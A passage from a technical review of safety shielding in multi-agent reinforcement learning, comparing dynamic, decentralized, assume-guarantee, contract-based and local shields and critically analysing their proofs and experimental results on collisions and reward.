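The proof assumes an exact and deterministic model, since one simulated run has to predict what will happen. The computation is centralized because it needs every robot's state and policy. How much the shield permits depends on the backup policy. If the backup policy only brakes, the shield treats a state as unsafe when the robot could avoid a collision only by speeding up.

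### Looking ahead without one

The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues combine look-ahead with changing groups of agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to one another, the algorithm merges their shields into one that covers all their states and actions. This removes the border between them, and so also the delay that factored shields cause. When the agents move apart, the shield splits again. If all the agents gather in one place, they share a central shield that covers only the next k steps.

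Each of these shields comes from a safety game like the one for a central shield, but with a clock, and the agents win if they avoid a violation until the clock reaches k. The algorithm computes a new shield when the current one expires or when an agent is about to leave the states it covers.

Xiao and colleagues state as a proposition that the agents are safe at every time step. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) also claim formal guarantees for both training and deployment in a shorter account, *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*. Brorholt and colleagues disagree, arguing that looking ahead k steps does not guarantee safety at all later times.

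The objection is correct. The proof of the proposition applies the argument for central shields to the lifetime of each dynamic shield. That argument relies on the initial state being in the winning region, but the proof doesn't show that this holds when the next shield takes over, and the old shield only had to prevent a violation until it expired.

The two robots in the corridor provide a counterexample. Suppose the look-ahead is three steps, and the robots approach each other, each at speed 3, with a gap of 19. If they keep their speed, the gap falls to 13, then 7, then 1. They don't crash within three steps, so the shield permits every move. It then expires, and even if both robots brake as hard as they can, they crash on the next step. A longer look-ahead doesn't help, because with a look-ahead of k steps the same thing happens from a gap of 6k + 1.

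Computing a new shield at every step would help only if k is large enough. Two steps are too few in this corridor. From speed 2 and a gap of 11, both robots could accelerate, which would leave a gap of 5. Braking on the next step would leave a gap of 1, so no crash would occur within the shield's horizon, but the robots could no longer stop in time. Three steps are enough because the elimination that produces the winning region finishes after two rounds. In general, k must be greater than the number of rounds. Xiao and colleagues let the user choose k and do not impose this condition.

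The proposition holds if agents can always stop at once, as on a grid, and if the algorithm always groups agents that could collide on the next step. Every collision-free state is then in the winning region, so looking one step ahead is enough. The proposition does not cover the particle tasks, where agents have momentum, even though tests with known dynamics recorded no collisions. *MAMPS* avoids this problem by requiring the look-ahead to end in a stable state, and a dynamic shield could do the same.

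Xiao and colleagues also describe a version in which a neural network learns the environment's dynamics. They claim safety "with high probability" for this version but give no bound on the probability. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model, which can build up over the k steps, could undermine the guarantee.

### Splitting a finished central shield

Melcer and colleagues wanted agents to need no communication once they start acting. Their method converts a finished central shield into individual shields, one for each agent. For this to work, the individual shields need two properties.

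The shield must be Cartesian, so that the agents can choose independently. It must also be unambiguous, meaning that each agent can work out the shield's next state from its own observations, without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a water valve. Water flows through an open valve only some of the time, and the agents see the flow but not the positions of each other's valves. If no water is flowing, an agent can't tell whether another agent's valve is closed or open but dry. If the central shield has different states for these two cases, the agent no longer knows which actions it is allowed to take.

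The algorithm builds the menus separately for each shield state and each observation. It starts with one joint action that the central shield permits, so every menu contains a single action. It then goes through the agents and tries to add their other actions one at a time. For each action, it lists every joint action that the addition would make possible given the current menus. It adds the action only if all of these joint actions are safe and none makes the next state ambiguous.

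In the crossing game, suppose the algorithm begins with (yield, yield) and considers car 1 first. Adding "go" to car 1's menu makes (go, yield) possible, which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it. Adding "go" to car 2's menu would make (yield, go) and (go, go) possible, and the algorithm rejects it because (go, go) is a crash. Car 1 may then go or yield, but car 2 may only yield.

Melcer and colleagues say that the algorithm gives one agent the "right of way". That agent may not leave another without a safe action, but otherwise the other has to accommodate whatever it might do. Which agent gets priority depends on the starting joint action and the order in which the algorithm considers the agents. If the algorithm had considered car 2 first, car 2 would have had the right of way. Safety doesn't depend on this choice, but the choice determines which car can ever go first in that state, and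 the algorithm makes it before either car has learned anything.

By the safety theorem, if the central shield enforces a specification and every action is always physically available, then the individual shields together enforce it too. The central shield would permit every combination of actions that the menus allow, and every agent tracks that shield's state correctly. By induction, the agents' joint action at every step is therefore one that the central shield would permit.

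If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, dividing it among the agents removes none of the joint actions it allows. Otherwise, Melcer and colleagues guarantee only that at least one joint action remains in every state. The greedy procedure can stop with very few. Suppose two agents each have actions a, b and c, and the safe joint actions are (a, a) and the four combinations of b and c. If the procedure starts from (a, a), it can add nothing, so each agent is left with one action. If it starts from (b, b), it ends up with all four combinations of b and c.

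The individual shields that Melcer and colleagues built allowed, on average, only slightly fewer joint actions than the central shield. Of the 25 joint actions available to two agents on the grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 per state and the individual shields 22.07. For particles with momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages cover all of the shield's states, including the many in which the agents are far apart and nothing needs blocking. The individual shields give up joint actions where agents compete for the same space, and the choice of joint action is likely to matter most there.

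Dividing the central shield took less than 30 seconds, and the computation this step needs grows only linearly with the shield's size. But the central shield must be computed first, so the method removes the communication without avoiding the exponential computation. Searching directly for individual shields is also difficult. Melcer and colleagues note that related problems in control theory are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

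### Relying on the car behind

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent rather than a central one. Each shield is computed from a small model that contains only the variables its agent can observe. In their line of cars, for example, each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between the two cars.

A small model can leave out dangers. In one example from Brorholt and colleagues, two agents each control one bit and see only that bit, and the only unsafe state is the one where both bits are 1. This is the crossing game again, with 1 meaning go. If each agent treats an observation as safe whenever at least one state that fits it is safe, both will accept 1, and together they can reach the unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues therefore count an observation as safe only if every state that fits it is safe. The shields are then sound,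 but they allow each agent to choose only 0.

It often leaves no shield at all. The cars are numbered from back to front, with car 1 at the rear, and the limit of 200 metres between neighbours still applies. If two cars touch, both are damaged and stop. Car 1 can have a shield of its own, but car 2 cannot, because car 1 might hit it from behind, and a damaged car can't keep to the distance limit with the car ahead. Car 2 may be unable to avoid the collision even if it can see car 1.

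The solution is to let car 2 assume that car 1 will not hit it. Car 1's shield already guarantees this. Car 3 can then rely on car 2, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues point out that human drivers reason in the same way. Computer scientists call it assume-guarantee reasoning and write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G, assuming A". With φᵢ for the property that agent i guarantees, the chain is

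⟨nothing⟩ agent 1 ⟨φ₁⟩, ⟨φ₁⟩ agent 2 ⟨φ₂⟩, ⟨φ₁ and φ₂⟩ agent 3 ⟨φ₃⟩, …

The theorem states that if every link holds, and the agents' shields always leave at least one joint action that all of them allow, the shields together guarantee φ₁, φ₂ and all the rest. The method computes agent 3's shield on the assumption that the first two agents might do anything compatible with φ₁ and φ₂. Their real shields may be stricter, but this only removes behaviour that agent 3's shield already accounts for.

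The order matters because circular assumptions can lead to a false conclusion. In the crossing game, car 1 can go safely as long as car 2 yields, and car 2 can go safely as long as car 1 yields. But if each car assumes the other will yield, both go. The ordered rule prevents this by making one car give its guarantee without relying on the other. If car 2 guarantees to yield, car 1 may go or yield. This is the same pair of menus that Melcer and colleagues' algorithm produces when it gives car 1 the right of way, except that here the designer chooses who has priority.

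Computing the shield for one car and the full range of 200 metres took 6.5 seconds. Since all the followers face the same problem, Brorholt and colleagues reused that shield for all nine agents in a line of ten cars. The cars need no communication on the road. Choosing the guarantees is the difficult part, and Brorholt and colleagues call it "an art" and leave it to the designer. The guarantees also require an order in which no agent relies on a later one, and not every task has such an order. For example, if two robots must each hold a door open for the other, neither naturally comes first.

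### Promises certified together

Adalat and colleagues allow agents' obligations to depend on each other circularly, and keep the reasoning sound by checking all the obligations together. In their method, a contract gives each agent an obligation in temporal logic, such as "car 2 always yields". Each agent may rely on all the others' obligations while it fulfils its own. Together, the obligations must imply the global safety specification.

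To check a contract, the method combines the environment's state with the state of one automaton per obligation, which records whether the agent has kept that obligation. It then looks for action rectangles, each made up of one non-empty menu per agent and all the joint actions those menus allow. With two agents, these joint actions form a rectangle in the joint-action table. The method shrinks the set of combined states as it does for the winning region, but keeps a state only if no agent has broken its obligation and some rectangle's joint actions all lead to states still in the set. It certifies the contract if the initial state belongs to the final set, which is the greatest fixed point.

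The soundness theorem follows by the same induction as for a central shield. The agents never leave this set, so they meet their obligations and the specification holds. The circular reasoning is sound because the fixed point establishes all the agents' guarantees simultaneously, so none depends on another agent's unproved guarantee.

A single joint action also counts as a rectangle, so a state survives whenever a central shield for the same obligations would have a safe move there. Agents lose options only when the method picks one rectangle per state, by default the one with the largest menus. In the crossing game, this rule would give one of the cars the option to go even if the contract only repeated the global specification. Adding the obligation that car 2 always yields determines that this car is car 1.

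Cautious menus can fail much more badly than they do at the crossing. In one benchmark, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The specification says that until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the runner's menu has to be safe even when the others walk off their plates, the runner can never enter a doorway, but it can cross if the other two are guaranteed to stay on them. In another benchmark, where agents must keep a route clear for a teammate, no set of cautious menus exists, because the owner of the route has no action that would move someone else out of the way.

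Adalat and colleagues also give a condition under which their method preserves the best safe return. The method searches a limited set of candidate contracts and keeps the certified ones in a library. Let π* be a deterministic joint policy with the highest team return among all safe policies. They prove that if some contract in the library permits everything π* does, then the best return available under the library equals that of π*. This holds because every policy that a certified contract permits is safe, so none has a higher return than π*, and one contract permits π* itself.

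The theorem's result depends mostly on this condition. The condition is certain to hold if the library includes a contract whose menus contain only the actions of π*, but the designer would already have to know the optimum to write that contract deliberately. In practice, the search tries short formulas and keeps those that pass. For the line of cars, it considered 12,001 candidates and certified 22, one of which imposed stricter obligations than the global specification. For a warehouse task, it certified 16 of 1,369, none of them stricter. The theorem also concerns only the team's total reward, so it guarantees nothing to an individual agent that would prefer a different safe outcome.

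A learning algorithm then chooses among the certified contracts, and another theorem shows that switching between them is safe if it happens between episodes. The theorem does not show that the choice converges. In the crossing game, a library could contain one contract in which car 1 yields and another in which car 2 does. Each car could then go first in some episodes, which a single fixed pair of menus would not allow.

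The fixed-point computation covers the states and actions of all agents together, along with the automata for their obligations, so it still grows exponentially with the number of agents. To act without communication, each agent must also be able to work out its current menu from its own observations and the name of the active contract. Adalat and colleagues define this as a separate condition, which certifying a contract does not establish.

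### Agents that see different things

Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method assumes that all agents can compute the same label for the current situation. That assumption fails whenever one agent sees something another does not, as is normal for robots with their own cameras. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extended the approach to agents with different observations. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes the 2024 method as using a solver for logical constraints to search for menus whose combinations all stay within the central shield's safe set.

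Yang and Yoshida's method is for cooperative problems in which each agent sees only part of the state and cannot communicate. The designer writes a specification in a small language whose basic statement requires the next state to lie in a given set. Statements can follow one another, repeat, or depend on a condition. A compiler turns the specification into a global shield, which tracks the states the system could be in and outputs the largest rectangle of safe actions it can find.

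The compiler then produces a local shield for each agent. An agent often cannot tell which state the global shield is in, so its local shield keeps a list of the states that fit the agent's observations so far. It permits only the actions on the agent's menu in every state on the list.

Memory helps these local shields even when the agents observe nothing. In one example, two blind agents must reach their targets in a small grid without meeting. Their observations never change, so a shield that reacts only to the current observation would have to allow the same actions at every step, and no fixed set of actions is safe. Yang and Yoshida instead specify a sequence of three states that leads both agents to their targets. The starting position is known, so each agent can follow its part of the sequence by counting steps.

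Sometimes an agent has no action that is allowed in every state it might be in. Suppose a car cannot tell whether it is approaching a crossing, where it must yield, or already in the middle of one, where it must go. Neither action is allowed in both cases. Yang and Yoshida call this shield failure, and with their less restrictive specification it occurred in up to 41% of runs in one test with three agents. A more restrictive specification avoided it, mostly by keeping the agents where they were.

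The way local shields combine menus also has a weakness. If the specification has already failed in some of the states on an agent's list, the local shield ignores those states unless the specification has failed in all of them. An agent may therefore keep acting when the true state is one of the failed ones. For a particular problem, the designer can check how much this matters with PRISM, a program that calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of an event across all policies. For the blind agents, PRISM calculated that the probabilities of a collision and of shield failure were both zero.

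All of these methods start from a given model and specification. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, studies the case where neither is available and trains the shield from experience, in cooperative tasks that all agents fully observe. Such a shield can't guarantee safety absolutely, for the same reason that a shield built on a model learned from samples can't.

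### The methods side by side

The last column of the table shows how many of the crossing game's three safe joint actions each method can keep in a single state.

| Method | Communication while acting | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | All agents, every step | Correct model of all agents together | Absolute | Every safe joint action (3 of 3) |
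| Factored shields | Agents with their region's shield, and shields with each other at borders | Correct model; a default action that is safe at borders | Absolute | As central inside a region (3 of 3), less at borders |
| Predictive shield with backup policy | All agents, every step | Exact deterministic model; stable start | Absolute | Whatever the backup policy can recover from (3 of 3) |
| Dynamic shields | Within each group of nearby agents | Accurate model; look-ahead long enough, or agents that can stop at once | Absolute only if the look-ahead condition holds | As central within a group (3 of 3) |
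| Decentralized shields | None | A finished central shield; the same label for all agents | Absolute | One set of menus per state (2 of 3) |
| Assume-guarantee shields | None | Guarantees from the designer, in a non-circular order | Absolute | Depends on the guarantees (at most 2 of 3) |
| Contract-based shields | None within an episode | Exact finite model; menus that agents can work out alone | Absolute | One set of menus per state and contract (2 of 3) |
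| Local shields for partial observation | None | Specification from the designer; known set of starting states | Checked for each problem; the shield can run out of actions | Shrinks as agents see less (at most 2 of 3) |

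## Experiments on safety violations and reward

If a shield's safety proof holds, experiments should show no violations. The proof doesn't cover reward, so researchers have to measure it. Most measurements with several learners come from small grid worlds with two to four agents. The largest experiments use a simulated line of ten cars and a model of a chemical plant with ten production units.

### Collisions with and without a shield

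ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields in four mazes named ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. Each of two agents earned 100 for reaching its own target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran ten test episodes, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They combined both shields with CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account only where it detects conflicts. The table shows the average reward, with collisions in parentheses.

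| Map | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.20 (20.3) | 89.53 (0.4) | 93.85 (0) | 93.74 (0) |
| Pentagon | −19.17 (11.6) | 88.96 (0.2) | 88.44 (0) | 84.88 (0) |
| MIT | 77.33 (0) | 30.38 (0.9) | 73.94 (0) | 37.96 (0) |
| SUNY | −160.18 (72.6) | 84.78 (0.3) | 88.44 (0) | 83.77 (0) |

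The collision figures only make sense as totals for ten test episodes. On SUNY, the independent learners took about 35 steps per episode, and with 73 collisions in each episode they would have lost about 2,200 points, far more than they did. Unshielded CQ-learning therefore produced between 0.02 and 0.09 collisions per episode. The independent learners did much worse on three of the maps, and raising their collision penalty did not reliably fix this. With either shield, there were no collisions on any map.

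The same team then trained four agents with MADDPG, a deep learning algorithm, on two navigation tasks called cross and antipodal. Across 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the cross task and 14,419 times in the antipodal task. The agents with factored shields never collided. The penalty for a collision was only one point, so the unshielded agents had a fairly weak incentive to avoid collisions.

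Melcer and colleagues returned to the four mazes and trained independent Q-learners for 2.5 million steps. They compared a central shield, decentralized shields and no shield, with ten random seeds for each combination and 100 test episodes per seed. Without a shield, the agents averaged between 0 and 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes, depending on the map and on whether the starting positions were fixed or random. With either kind of shield, they had none. Melcer (2024) reports in a project poster that shielded agents also had no collisions during training, while unshielded agents had thousands.

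Momentum makes the difference between shielded and unshielded agents much larger. In a second task, two particles had to change their relative position without colliding or drifting more than ten cells apart in either direction. When the agents started from random positions and could see their relative position but not their relative speed, unshielded agents averaged 115.7 violations per 100 test episodes. When they could also see the speed, they averaged 2.8. The shielded agents committed no violations in either version, because the shield's internal state tracks recent movement even when the agents cannot observe it.

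Yang and Yoshida's local shields gave the same result for agents that move at random. On small grids crowded with obstacles, between 73% and 99% of unshielded runs ended in a collision, and no shielded run did. However, their specification is weaker than the one for the mazes, because it forbids two agents from occupying the same cell but allows them to swap cells, which both maze studies count as a collision.

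### What a count of zero can establish

Suppose a system completes n independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate per episode were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Melcer and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes for each shield, map and type of start, which bounds the violation rate at about 0.3%. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ran 100 per map, which bounds it at about 3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a warehouse that ran 10,000 such episodes a day could have 30 collisions a day.

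Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the test episodes were not fully independent. The 1,000 episodes came from ten training runs, and the 100 episodes within each run used the same pair of trained policies. The sample size for estimating how often training produces an unsafe pair is therefore ten, and ten successes only put an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. In Melcer and colleagues' data, agents without a shield also had zero violations in 1,000 test episodes on the MIT and SUNY maps when starting positions were fixed. When starting positions varied, agents trained without a shield averaged 0.4 violations per 100 episodes on the same maps. Anyone who saw only the fixed-start results could have concluded that these maps did not need a shield, so zero violations in a test is poor evidence that a learned policy is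 safe.

A safety proof covers every episode, every start in the winning region and every policy, but only if its premises hold. The experiments are useful mainly for checking those premises. A collision under a shield would reveal an error in the abstraction or the code. Such errors are a real possibility, since Melcer and colleagues found bugs in early versions of their abstractions.

Training tests a shield's abstraction better than evaluation does, because exploring agents reach states that trained agents avoid. An abstraction that is wrong only next to a wall, for example, will fail only there. The ten training runs with factored shields in each navigation task amount to 200,000 episodes without a collision. That is much stronger evidence than 100 evaluation episodes, although it comes from simulators whose rules the shield designers knew. None of these experiments tests whether an abstraction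 fits a physical system.

### Does the shield cost reward?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that their shields guarantee safety "without compromising the quality of learned policies". Their table mostly supports this for the central shield, but the claim is too strong for factored shields. Compared with unshielded CQ-learning, the central shield raised reward by 4.3 on ISR, 43.6 on MIT and 3.7 on SUNY, and lowered it by 0.5 on Pentagon. Factored shields raised reward by 4.2 on ISR and 7.6 on MIT, but lowered it by 4.1 on Pentagon and 1.0 on SUNY. In the antipodal task, the unshielded agents earned more than the shielded ones, as they acknowledge.

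Agents can do well on the MIT map without a shield. Unshielded independent Q-learning scored 77.33 there with no collisions, which is better than CQ-learning with a central shield. Unshielded CQ-learning did badly on the map for some reason, and the large gain came from the shield making up most of the shortfall.

Melcer and colleagues tested a different algorithm on the same maps, probably with much more training. Their rewards differ slightly from the earlier study's because the agents receive the bonus of 100 only when both have reached their goals. The table gives the average return and its standard error over ten seeds. The last column gives violations per 100 test episodes without a shield.

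| Start and map | Central shield | Decentralized shields | No shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed, SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Random, ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
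| Random, MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Random, SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |

The large gain on MIT no longer appears. In all eight rows, the returns with and without the central shield differ by at most about two standard errors of the difference, so these data show no clear effect of the central shield on return.

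Melcer and colleagues describe the decentralized shields as performing comparably, with the best method in each row generally within the margin of error. That holds for fixed starts, but with random starts the decentralized shields fell behind the unshielded agents by 7.5 points on ISR, 8.8 on Pentagon and 4.2 on SUNY. These gaps are 2.4 to 3.1 times their standard errors. One such gap in eight comparisons might be luck, but three in the same direction probably are not. On MIT, the decentralized shields were slightly ahead.

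The losses on Pentagon seem to come from occasional failures rather than a small drop in reward in every run. A standard error of 5.8 over ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with about 1 for the unshielded agents on this map. One or two very bad seeds would produce this pattern.

### Why reward can rise

When collisions carry a penalty, part of the gain in reward from shielding comes from avoiding that penalty, and would appear even if the agents otherwise behaved exactly as before. In the momentum task with random starts and hidden speeds, the return was 33.2 without a shield, 70.8 with a central shield and 80.5 with decentralized shields. The unshielded agents averaged 1.157 violations per episode and lost 30 points for each. That comes to about 35 points per episode, nearly the whole difference between them and the agents with a central shield.

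In the mazes, this effect is small. On MIT, adding the central shield to CQ-learning raised the reward by 43.6 points. Avoiding collisions accounts for less than 3 of these points, and shorter routes account for about 15, since the average episode fell from 43 steps to 28. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions also helps because these actions can destabilise learning. Their reward curves are consistent with this, since the spread between unshielded runs tends to reach lower than the spread between runs with a central shield, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

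Collisions can also end an episode before the agents have finished the task. The clearest case is an experiment by Yang and Yoshida in which two agents moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, both agents reached their targets in 27% of runs and collided in the other 73%. With a permissive shield, and with each agent seeing two cells in every direction, both reached their targets in 93% of runs. The agents learned nothing in either condition, so they succeeded more often only because no shielded run ended in a collision.

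A shield can also remove the need for an agent to learn how to stay safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded agent learned its task in a grid patrolled by an adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. Only one agent was learning in that experiment, and the shield already accounted for the adversary's worst behaviour.

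With several learners, a stricter shield sometimes leads to more reward than a looser one. In the momentum task, when agents could not see their speeds, the decentralized shields permitted slightly fewer joint actions than the central one, but agents using them earned about ten points more with random starts and twelve more with fixed starts. Melcer and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that giving each agent a fixed set of allowed actions makes it more predictable to its partner. When the agents could see their speeds, they earned the same reward under both kinds of shield, 91.6 with fixed starts and 94.6 with random ones.

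### Nine cars and a chemical plant

Brorholt and colleagues report the largest reward gains for the line of ten cars, in which nine agents follow a car driven by the environment. Each agent's cost is the sum of its distances to the car in front over 100 seconds, so lower is better. Agents that chose at random among the actions their shields permitted had a total cost of 71,871, compared with 26,435 for trained agents. If the cost counts each distance once a second, the average gap between cars fell from about 80 metres to 29.

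The trained agents learned one at a time, through cascading learning. The car behind the leader learned first, then the next car learned to follow it, and so on down the line. Shields make this order possible because they let each car depend only on the cars ahead. Without shields, a car would also depend on the car behind, which might crash into it.

In the same experiment, Brorholt and colleagues also trained a single policy to choose the actions of all nine cars under the same shields. It barely improved on random choice, even with more training. With three accelerations per car, it had to choose among 19,683 joint actions at every step. The shields alone did not make this problem learnable, so training the agents in order accounts for much of the success in this experiment.

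Their unshielded comparison is MAPPO, a widely used deep multi-agent algorithm, with a cost penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state. They chose the penalty by doubling it from 100 until safety began to worsen. MAPPO's cost often exceeded 100,000, mostly because of the penalties, and a significant share of its episodes remained unsafe after training. But its best policy had a cost of 16,854, well below that of the shielded agents. Its cars drove very close together, about 19 metres apart on average, at the risk of a crash.

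The chemical plant has a more complicated network of dependencies. Each of its ten units has a storage tank and draws material from other units for free or buys it from outside at varying prices. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run dry. One of these two units cannot guarantee this alone because its outside supplier cannot cover the demand, so each unit's shield also keeps that unit's tank from running empty. Computing the shields took less than a second. Cascading learning had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy controlling all the units and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO result.

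The two case studies by Brorholt and colleagues show that shields and ordered training together can produce good, safe policies for nine or ten agents, at least in systems with a suitable order. They also say that applying shields during learning significantly improves the policies obtained from a given amount of training, but the experiments do not isolate that effect because the shielded and unshielded agents used different learning algorithms. Isolating it would have required comparison with an unshielded cascading learner or a shielded MAPPO, and the experiments included neither.

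### Why reward can fall

An unsafe policy sometimes performs better at the task. The best MAPPO policy risked a crash and had a lower cost than any shielded policy in the experiment, and the unshielded agents in the antipodal task earned more reward while colliding. In such cases, meeting the safety specification may require giving up some reward, even with a perfect shield.

Melcer and colleagues note that the arbitrary choices their algorithm makes when building a shield, such as which agent gets the right of way, could also affect performance. This may explain the losses with random starts, where the agents meet in many different configurations, but they did not test this by varying the choices.

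On Pentagon and SUNY, the delay that factored shields cause at borders added one or two steps compared with a central shield, and agents earned 3.6 and 4.7 points less. On MIT, factored shields added only 1.6 steps to the average episode, but the reward was 36 points lower. At one point per step, delay accounts for less than 2 of those points. The rest must come from something else, such as agents hitting walls or, if the reported reward includes them, the penalties for corrected actions.

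A shield can also interfere with learning. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that replacing an agent's actions can slow its exploration. They suggest choosing a replacement close to the original action or, if the learner ranks its actions, its second choice. Melcer and colleagues' post-posed shields replaced a blocked action with an arbitrary safe one, which is easier to implement but gives the learner less control over what it explores.

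The problem is worse when the shield changes during training. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer and colleagues trained a shield and the agents' policies at the same time, without a model or a specification. The method significantly reduced violations in a grid world and in the cooking game Overcooked. But the policies sometimes made one action about 10²⁰⁰ times more likely than the next most likely one. If the shield then learned that this action was unsafe, the updates became so large that they caused numerical errors. Melcer and colleagues had to limit how far apart the probabilities could get.

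### Permissiveness and synthesis time

Yang and Yoshida's comparison of two specifications fits the natural expectation that agents earn more reward under a shield that permits more actions. In the four-by-four grid with two agents, the conservative shield often forced agents to stay in place, and they reached both targets in only 5% of runs, compared with 93% under the permissive shield. Both shields prevented every collision. An agent that never moves is also safe, so readers can learn little about a shield from a result of zero collisions unless the paper also reports task success.

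However, the permissive shield works poorly when agents can't see far. When they could see nothing beyond their own cell, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 33% of runs, and the success rate fell to 30%. In the three-agent test, the shield failed in 41% of runs, and the agents reached all the targets in only 26%. Extending their view from one cell to two cut the failures to 2% and raised the success rate to 53%.

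The average number of permitted actions is a much weaker guide. On the maze maps, the decentralized shields kept about 95% of the central shield's joint actions and still lost several points on some maps with random starts. In the momentum task, they kept 96% and gained points when speeds were hidden.

Adalat and colleagues define permissiveness for each agent as the share of its available actions that the shield allows in a given state. They argue against maximising it, because a shield can allow many useless actions and still exclude the coordinated choice that earns the most reward. They therefore choose between certified contracts by the reward the team earns.

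Synthesis time matters mainly because it limits which experiments are possible. In the car problem, Brorholt and colleagues could extend only the separate shields to ten cars and the full range of distances. They did not train agents with a central shield, even on the reduced three-car problem, for which computing one had taken 78 minutes. Their experiment therefore shows how much time separate shields save, but not how much reward agents lose by using them instead of a central shield.

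### Contracts across six tasks

Adalat and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 15 learning methods on six cooperative tasks. Eight methods had no shield, five used ordinary shields and two used contracts. The tasks were train routing, wire routing, foraging, warehouse delivery, the pressure-plate task and a small version of the line of cars. Most were tiny; the train task, for example, had two trains on a seven-by-three grid and lasted at most 12 steps.

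In the warehouse, wire-routing and pressure-plate tasks, no ordinary factorised shield could enforce the specification, because each agent's allowed actions would have had to be safe whatever the other agents did. Contracts made decentralised shielding possible in all three. This is the study's clearest result, and it does not depend on any reward curve.

The reward results are positive but harder to interpret. Where ordinary factorised shields were available, the contract methods earned more reward than the methods using those shields, and approached the reward of a shielded learner that controlled all agents centrally. For the pressure-plate task, the researchers gave the ordinary shielded methods a substitute shield that keeps the runner out of every doorway. Since the runner must pass through the doors to reach the goal, a contract that opens them was bound to do better. In the warehouse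 and wire-routing tasks, the only other shielded method was the central one.

The researchers ran each method three times, for a million steps, and reported reward as smoothed curves with 95% confidence bands. With only three runs, a standard 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 2.3 for ten runs, so small differences between methods could easily be noise.

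The paper's main text mentions up to 12,001 candidate contracts and up to 390 certified ones, but these maxima come from different tasks. The line of cars had 12,001 candidates. The foraging, train routing and wire routing tasks each had 4,097, and the search certified 390 for foraging, 337 for train routing and 81 for wire routing. Only two certified contracts in train routing added anything to the global specification, and at most one did in each of the other tasks.

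A larger library did not always help. In the foraging task, some certified contracts were safe but earned little, so the researchers switched off the bonus that makes the selection algorithm try neglected contracts again. Choosing between contracts added almost nothing to the training time, not counting the time needed to build the library.

### What a flat reward curve shows

Most of these papers also report that their agents converged. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues infer from their reward curves that shields do not prevent convergence. Melcer and colleagues state that 2.5 million steps were enough for convergence in every variation. Brorholt and colleagues say that cascading learning converges quickly to very similar policies, and Adalat and colleagues describe their contract methods as converging towards the central learner's reward. In each case, the evidence is that average reward levelled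 off or that separate runs gave similar results.

The flat averaged reward curve suggests that more training of the same kind would not have changed the reported rewards much, but it does not establish that the policies stopped changing. If the agents in each pair kept switching which one waits in a corridor, and did so at different times in different seeds, the average over ten seeds would still be flat. Smoothing, as in Adalat and colleagues' plots, also hides short cycles within a run.

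None of these studies reports a best-response gap, so none shows that the trained agents reached or came close to an equilibrium. In the mazes, the gap would have been quick to compute. The largest map has 230 cells, which gives at most 52,900 combinations of positions for two agents, and a computer can find a best response in a problem of that size in seconds or minutes.

In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' version of the mazes, each agent has its own target and reward, so an agent that regularly gives way might gain by refusing to. The average reward doesn't show whether it would. In Melcer and colleagues' version, the agents share the main bonus, so it is more likely that both are stuck with poor policies that neither can improve alone. The bad seeds on Pentagon could be cases of this, or runs that had not finished learning. A near-zero gain from changing one agent's policy alone would point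 to the first explanation, and a large gain to the second.

Brorholt and colleagues' training order comes closest to producing an equilibrium by design. Each car learns its best policy against the cars ahead, whose policies are already fixed, and the cars behind do not affect its cost. If every stage found an exact optimum, no car could gain by changing its policy alone, so the result would be a Nash equilibrium of the shielded game. The researchers prove that if every optimum is also unique, no car can do better without another doing worse. However, the learning algorithm only approximates these optima, and the experiments do not measure how much any car could still gain by changing its policy.

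## Experiments in games whose equilibria are known

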